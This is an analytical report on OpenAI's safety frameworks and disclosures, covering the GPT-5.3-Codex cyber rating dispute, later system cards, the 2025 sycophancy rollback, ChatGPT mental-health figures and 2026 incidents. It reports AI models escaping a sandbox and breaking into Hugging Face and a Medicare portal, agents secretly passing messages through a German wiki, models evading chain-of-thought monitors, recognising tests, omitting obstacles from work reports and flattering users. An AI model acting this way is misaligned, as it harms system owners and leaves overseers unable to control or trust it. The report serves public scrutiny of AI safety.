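According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. The company applied the rating because it could not rule out these abilities after the model became the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests.

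GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, varied between tests. The two models scored the same on professional-level hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a gap of about one challenge among the 34 that OpenAI ran. The clearest gain was in simulated computer networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts.

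The networks had no defenders watching them, and OpenAI warned that high scores on all three tests were necessary for the High level but not sufficient. Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in another set, which covered planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Because the evidence was mixed, OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Zvi credited the company for choosing the more cautious rating.

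### The disputed row

The framework's table lists the risk at each capability level and what OpenAI must do about it. At the High level in cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect OpenAI against its own model. A misaligned model that was also a skilled hacker could, for example, disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control it.

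The list contains no condition about how independently the model can work, but the risk column mentions one. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, read the list literally. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the group said the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. The group argued that this also broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

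OpenAI had already addressed this objection in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had intended to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions of the framework. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

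Several outside readers found the passage unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan" or update it before the release. Zvi thought the passage was clear and the policy it described was the right one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also rejected the claim of ambiguity, according to Gallagher's later account for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

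All of them wrote after the dispute began. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety policies, had already described cyber as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment" in his April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

### What each reading needs

The critics read the list of requirements literally, without using the risk column beside it to narrow its meaning. OpenAI reads the risk column as limiting the list, so that a safeguard applies only when every part of the risk it addresses is present. This reading is coherent, and the drafters may have wanted it, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape human control. But the table doesn't state that condition, and most readers wouldn't infer it because the risks and requirements are in separate columns.

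A second table in the framework has a row for long-range autonomy, which lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as the response for any model that is High or Critical in any field. OpenAI can cite this row as evidence that it always thought of the safeguards and autonomy together. But the row also weakens OpenAI's case. If autonomous High models already need such a report, the separate requirement in the cyber row adds little unless it covers models without autonomy. This isn't conclusive, because drafters do repeat themselves, but the critics have the better case on the wording alone.

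They also need three facts. The first is that a precautionary rating triggers the same duties as a proven one, which OpenAI accepted when it wrote that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The second is that OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale. This is likely, because the card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" that covers internal use of Codex through OpenAI's standard tools, though it gives no number of users.

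Finally, OpenAI's safeguards must have fallen short of the High standard. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed a model's actions afterward instead of stopping them as they happened. The company wrote in the card that this did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

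Even so, OpenAI could have satisfied the critics' reading without building anything new. The framework's appendix lists several claims that can establish protection against a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, which the developer supports with tests of long-range autonomy. Both readings therefore depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long enough to be dangerous. OpenAI had to show that it could not if the critics are right, whereas on OpenAI's reading the safeguards were unnecessary as long as the model in fact lacked that ability.

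OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Its spokesperson said that expert judgement inside the company, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. In the card, OpenAI credits the group with a finding on the safeguards against malicious users, but the group's judgement on autonomy became public only because a reporter asked.

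There was also contrary evidence, some of it in the same card. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated-network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's safety argument about autonomy depended on the model being unable to do harm, and Apollo noted that such gains may weaken arguments of that kind.

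None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out something like a complete cyberattack without direction, deceiving people where necessary. Apollo's tasks were short, and Irregular's results on multi-stage attacks support OpenAI's position. OpenAI may well have been right about the model. But it said only that it had not seen this autonomy, and the requirement, as the critics read it, was that its tests rule it out.

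Zvi thought OpenAI also failed on its own reading. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, and he argued that it should have done the same for autonomy. That is inconsistent, but it is harder to call it a violation, because the framework treats autonomy as a subject for research and sets no High level for it. Giving a model the higher rating when in doubt is also OpenAI's practice, not a general rule of the framework.

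For the legal charge to hold, the Preparedness Framework must also have been the document that California law required OpenAI to follow in February. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion.

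The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), Nolan reported that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Because these were newer models, the incident can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it removed OpenAI's main reason for omitting the safeguards from later models.

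Experts also asked whether these models had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", a rare public reference to the last step of its published review process.

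### A separate framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under the California law, and it is also the public summary of the company's framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

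Anyone who makes a complaint like the Midas Project's about a later model will therefore have to base it on a different text. The middle tier for cyber offence in that text repeats the earlier High definition almost word for word. But the table gives only a description and examples for each tier and lists no required safeguards, so it has no counterpart to the sentence that caused the dispute. The top tier likewise repeats the earlier Critical definition but omits the instruction to halt development. Under a general rule for every tier, if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures bring that risk down.

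Anthropic had already made a similar division. Gallagher criticises it for publishing a thin compliance document just before the California law took effect, while its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Separating the two is defensible, because a company may write more ambitious plans if it can't be fined for missing a target. But it also gives outsiders more legal leverage over the compliance document than over the voluntary policy, which contains more for them to check.

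The new document requires more than the old one in some respects. It treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks, although OpenAI calls most of its tiers for them exploratory. It provides for risk assessment during development, before release and after release, and it makes approval for continued development and internal use depend on the remaining risk. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts inform the justification.

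### Publishing the argument as well as the results

This kind of written justification resembles what engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is useful to outsiders because it connects the test results to the decision, so a reader who accepts every result can still point to a flawed step in the argument.

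OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already have roughly this form, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card includes a public summary of one. OpenAI accepts in the summary that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak, a method that defeats its cyber safeguards across many requests. It considers the risk small enough mainly because such jailbreaks are hard to find, monitoring will still catch the people who use them, and the company can quickly fix those that become public.

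The card contains enough evidence to test the first two. OpenAI's hired red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, or one for every 229 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. It used a single message and, with up to 200 tries, succeeded on roughly 78% of the forbidden requests in a set that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI noted that skilled groups succeeded faster than unskilled ones, and its cyber safeguards most need to stop skilled attackers.

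On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitoring system caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers. The set included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the system may perform better on ordinary traffic. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged in this set were dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms could delay its staff in finding a real attacker.

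The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks should not block the release. The card gives enough detail for a reader to dispute both judgements. It contains no comparable argument about the danger from a misaligned model inside the company, because OpenAI had decided that the framework did not require one.

The published summary still leaves out material that could help attackers, and OpenAI's new commitment is to document its justification, not to publish it. The most useful part to publish would be the conditions under which the justification stops holding. If OpenAI had published a statement in February that its case for using GPT-5.3-Codex internally depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and had specified what result would count as autonomy, everyone could have seen when a later model needed a new case.

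### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

The cancelled launch is some evidence that the review works, because cancelling a launch costs a company money and gives its competitors an advantage. If a panel approves every model, outsiders can't tell from the approvals alone whether it is careful or a formality. The reported reason for the cancellation also concerns the model's own behavior, the kind of risk that OpenAI had set aside in February.

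Without a failure rate, outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. They also can't tell whether it arose in a harmless exercise or on a live network. The report doesn't establish whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against the release or leadership acted first, or whether the model missed a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand. Staff may also keep using a model after its public release is shelved.

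The Preparedness Framework does little to fill these gaps, because OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments". OpenAI need not publish a card for a model that fails its review, even though that model's failures may be more informative than another model's passes. OpenAI could fix this with a short notice that gives the name of the test, the failure rate, the limit, and whether the model is still used internally, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

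### The GPT-6.2 Astra card

OpenAI's next card, from November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risks. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model the company has released that it considers High in AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework defines that level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

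The framework requires only stronger security controls at that level. OpenAI's card covers more than that, and much of the added material was missing in February. It has a section on internal deployment and describes wider monitoring for misalignment and stronger containment of models during training and testing. It also explains how a model that helps with AI research could do harm. The model might alter test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead staff about an experiment, and the damage could pass unnoticed into later models.

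OpenAI also reports that the new models are worse in several ways. Both were more likely than September's GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought.

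OpenAI found that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The last two results, test awareness and weaker monitoring, make such test results less reassuring, as with Gemini 4 Argon. By reporting both problems, OpenAI gave readers reason to doubt the card's more favourable findings.

The Critical rating is harder to check because the rule on halting development depends on whether OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the November card, OpenAI writes that it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet", which compares them with its earlier safeguards rather than with a standard. To judge whether OpenAI followed its rule, a reader needs to know the Critical standard and when OpenAI adopted it.

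The card's headline comparisons are between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. Readers cannot tell from them how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with the model OpenAI withheld in between, or whether OpenAI has fixed the fault that led it to withhold that model.

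## ChatGPT after release: the sycophancy rollback and the figures on users in distress

System cards describe a model before most of its users have tried it. OpenAI has twice published unusually detailed information about ChatGPT after its release. In May 2025 it explained how it came to release an update that flattered people, and in October 2025 it estimated how many users each week show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

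### How the flattering update passed review

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. The model was praising people too readily, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

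In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said almost nothing about the review. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is detailed enough for readers to reconstruct what happened.

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting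 sycophancy.

The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
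| A/B test | A small number of users get the new version, and staff compare their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the review. No one had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

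OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The new training signal rewarded answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test partly measured user ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass.

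OpenAI changed several launch rules as a result. Staff would add sycophancy tests to the review and give more weight to expert testers' judgment. They would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if they couldn't measure the problem precisely. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

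### What the failure made public

OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches", and it had not properly announced this update because it expected the effect to be small. A card would probably have helped little anyway. It would have shown good scores on the tests OpenAI ran without mentioning the one that was missing, and developers seldom publish a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off. OpenAI disclosed the missing test and its testers' concerns in May because it had to explain how such an obvious fault had got through. Its Preparedness Framework does not commit it to publishing internal disagreements, so the May post is a rare account of one and of how the company settled it.

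The post still leaves out how many testers objected, how many users took part in the trial, how strongly they preferred the new version and who made the decision. OpenAI published the account voluntarily, before some laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, so it chose what to disclose.

Accounts like this also depend on the public noticing the fault. Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery within minutes. But a user who encounters a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 may think it was a one-off error, and only the company can count how often it happens.

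### Three weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, contains counts of this kind.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

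In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. Some people appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* gives the first number correctly but reports that 2.4 million people confided suicidal thoughts, twice what the percentage implies. That total matches the sum of the suicide and attachment groups, which would count some people twice.

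The figures count signs of psychosis in what people write, so Landymore is also wrong to treat them as a measure of the psychosis that ChatGPT causes. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to follow people over time or compare them with similar people who don't use it.

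To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides (it calls them taxonomies) that describe the signs of each kind of distress and good and bad responses to it. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. A detection system then flags conversations that seem to match. OpenAI describes the usual trade-off between *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category, and *recall*, the share of real cases that the system finds. It accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but reports neither figure in the post.

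### How false alarms distort a rare rate

Suppose that 700 of one million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a rate of 0.07%. A detection system finds 80% of them, or 560 people. It correctly clears 99.9% of the other users but wrongly flags the remaining 999. The system flags 1,559 people in total, so the measured rate is 0.16%, more than double the true rate, and almost two thirds of the people flagged show no such signs.

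Readers have the reverse problem, because they know the published rate and want the true one. If 0.07% were simply the share of users the system flagged, the true rate would depend heavily on its error rates. The error rates below are invented.

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | Real cases found | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 80% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
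| 0.01% | 50% | 0.12% | 960,000 |

A system that wrongly flagged 0.07% of unaffected users could produce the whole published figure. An error rate of one message in 100,000 would be enough to exceed that level among unaffected users who send 100 messages a week, because the system would wrongly flag about 0.1% of them, assuming the errors are independent.

False alarms can also hide a change in the true number of cases. In the first row of the table, if that number halved, the share of users flagged would fall only from 0.07% to 0.06%.

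OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates, for example by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations. If it published the precision and recall, readers could make the correction themselves. It warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers and that later figures may not be comparable. The rates are still useful because they suggest that the number of people involved is probably in the hundreds of thousands, which nobody outside the company could have established.

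### How much the model improved

The three rates describe users but don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update on 3 October had cut the share of responses in real use that fell short of its standards by 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It published only these changes and, like Google in its Gemini 2.5 cards, gave no starting rates.

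OpenAI does give absolute scores for its offline tests. On difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the October version, so failures fell by 89%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built these tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. The August version was therefore bound to score badly, and some of the improvement may come from how staff chose the cases.

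Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% fewer undesirable ones on mental health than with GPT-4o, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the others, but they are relative to an older model, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. How good that is depends on how many responses they approved. Two clinicians choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half the responses, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%, so 71% could be well above chance or barely above it. Experts do disagree about how to answer someone in crisis, but that disagreement makes an automated score of 92% hard to interpret.

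### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) appeared four months later, in February. It describes new safeguards and lawsuits and reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but it doesn't update the three rates.

OpenAI has continued to measure bad responses in real use. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) includes early results from A/B tests, but describes them only as improvements or regressions with high or low statistical confidence. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low confidence. OpenAI warned that the measurements had "wide error bars" because bad responses are rare and the trials were relatively small.

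That warning matters for a decision OpenAI made in August 2026. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on self-harm in long simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users.

This looks similar to April 2025, when one kind of test also pointed to a problem and an A/B test looked good. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It has a better defence this time, because this A/B test measured how often the model gave bad responses instead of whether users were pleased.

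But a trial can easily miss a real increase. Suppose each version handles one million messages. At OpenAI's October rate, about 500 of them would contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model mishandles 2% of those and the new one mishandles 3%, they give ten and fifteen bad responses. Even if the two models were equally safe, the new one would give at least five more bad responses than the old one about one time in six by chance, so staff could not treat that gap as proof that the new model was less safe. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its trial, so readers can't tell whether "no increase" means that the model was safe or that the trial was too small.

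OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, also shows an earlier decline. The share of acceptable responses in simulated self-harm conversations was 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI accurately described the newest model as largely comparable to the one before it, but the failure rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2 Instant, from 2.4% to 8.7%. The card doesn't give the number of conversations, so some of this increase may be noise. To its credit, OpenAI published all the scores, so readers can see the decline. In both the May and August cards, it said it would investigate why its offline and online tests disagreed.

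By October, OpenAI was reporting much better results. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI found about 99% of newer models' responses acceptable in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even with a 1% failure rate per response, 39% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure if failures were independent. The simulations are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

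Outsiders have confirmed some of the improvement. Digital Trends mentions a study involving City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and work by the non-profit lab Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Researchers can check how a model responds by running their own test conversations, but these don't show how many real users are in distress.

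### The evaluation hubs

OpenAI also publishes safety results on its website between major launches. In May 2025, its *Safety evaluations hub* showed results for four kinds of test: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported the hub's launch and the expectation of regular updates. OpenAI committed only to updating the hub "periodically" and called the results a subset of its safety tests.

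A newer site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, collects system cards and addenda, including one for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. OpenAI adds entries when it releases or updates models, rather than on a fixed schedule. It also revises old entries. On 22 September 2026, it corrected the health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. It recorded the change in a dated log, where returning readers can see why the scores changed.

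Both sites are useful for following a model's test scores, although OpenAI often changes the tests. The same August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in the October addendum and 69% in the GPT-5.1 card two weeks later. The sites mostly show how models handle selected prompts. Readers can't learn from a better jailbreak score whether the share of users in crisis has risen since October 2025.

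### Which real-use figures become public

OpenAI does publish other figures from real use. In a January 2026 report, it said that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare and called the product "an important ally", according to The Independent's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. In its first report on teenagers, issued in October, it said that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

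OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often users in similar conversations would have paused or stopped within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group and comparing that group with those who saw it.

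On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when testers using teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. It used little more than a dozen accounts, which is enough to show that alerts sometimes fail but too few to show how often. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts its system should have sent in a month and how many arrived within an hour.

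Google, Meta and xAI have published no well-known equivalent of OpenAI's three rates. Anthropic has published aggregated studies of how people use its model Claude, including for emotional support, but these classify conversations and don't give the weekly share of users in crisis. Mills Rodrigo (2026) had to rely largely on surveys in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. In one panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. He blames much of the gap in knowledge on the companies' "intentional opacity".

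The companies have little incentive to change this. OpenAI's figures led to headlines about hundreds of thousands of users in crisis, and a competitor can avoid such headlines by publishing nothing. OpenAI now faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would closely read any new rate it published.

### Privacy and who may look

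Privacy is a better reason for caution. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and they may stop if they think someone is reading. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* cites the "uniquely private nature" of these conversations to explain why the company doesn't report users at risk of self-harm to the police. Human reviewers may refer a case to the police if someone else is in imminent danger.

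Privacy is a strong objection to publishing conversations but a much weaker one to publishing totals. A figure of 0.07% of 800 million people identifies nobody. Totals for small groups, such as users of one age in one town, are riskier, but a company can merge those groups or leave them out. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations for its October estimates, so publishing the estimates exposed nothing more about any user.

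Someone could object to the scanning itself as an intrusion, which aggregated analysis reduces but does not remove. In Anthropic's version, a model summarises conversations and groups the summaries by theme, so analysts see descriptions of large groups instead of individual chats. The software still processes every conversation in the sample, and an analyst who sees only the summaries may not notice if the model has misjudged the originals.

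Outside researchers could check a company's figures without taking any data away. They could run their own detection software on the company's systems and receive only the totals, or examine conversations with names removed in a secure setting under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already uses de-identified conversations in some of its tests. Users could also volunteer their histories, although the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

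Privacy makes recall harder to check than precision. A researcher can measure precision by reading a few hundred conversations that the system flagged, but measuring recall also requires searching unflagged conversations for missed cases. At a true rate of 0.07%, a researcher would have to read the messages of 10,000 randomly chosen users to find about seven real cases, and almost all of the 10,000 would have given no sign of distress. Researchers can read fewer messages by concentrating on conversations that the system nearly flagged, but they would still have to read some of the rest to find the cases it missed completely.

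## The 2026 agent break-ins and what each company disclosed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests or training. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. Some of the models were never meant for release, so no system card could have warned the owners about them. Owners who had not noticed an intrusion depended on the developer to report it.

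### Six cases and their dates

In the cases with a detailed public account, an agent got stuck on a task and looked for help on systems it had no permission to use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer meant to contain them. In June, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the Medicare case, with dates taken mostly from government emails.

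OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. The company acknowledged it on 5 September, after a press report, and said such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

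According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an event from May. The Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life, in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, describes that event as Gemini gaining access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

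| Event | Company's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July: 9 days after the break-in began, 1 day after the alert | 21 July: 10 days after the break-in began |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) | By 12 August: up to 54 days after the event | 10 September: 83 days after the event, at least 29 after discovery | 24 September, by the Australian government: 97 days after the event |
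| OpenAI agents use a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | 5 September, after a press report |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, in tests going back to April | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | 30 July: three to four months after the earliest tests |
| Meta models enter outside systems | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | September, after a press report: at least three months after the event |

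The two middle columns matter most for judging a company's conduct. Google's three-month gap could mean that it found the problem late and acted at once, or that it knew in May and said nothing. The table is also a small sample, because by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

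### How Hugging Face and OpenAI came to compare notes

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI agent had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It did not know whose agent it was, was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

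On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible and said so publicly a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

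In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. It said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with some of their safeguards off. A week later, it added a dated update saying that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

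Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing the claims would be a failure of reporting, but corrections of this kind are not, because a dated correction lets readers see what a company knew and when.

### The warnings in OpenAI's technical report

On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report covering the test environment, the attack, the company's response and the changes it plans. OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

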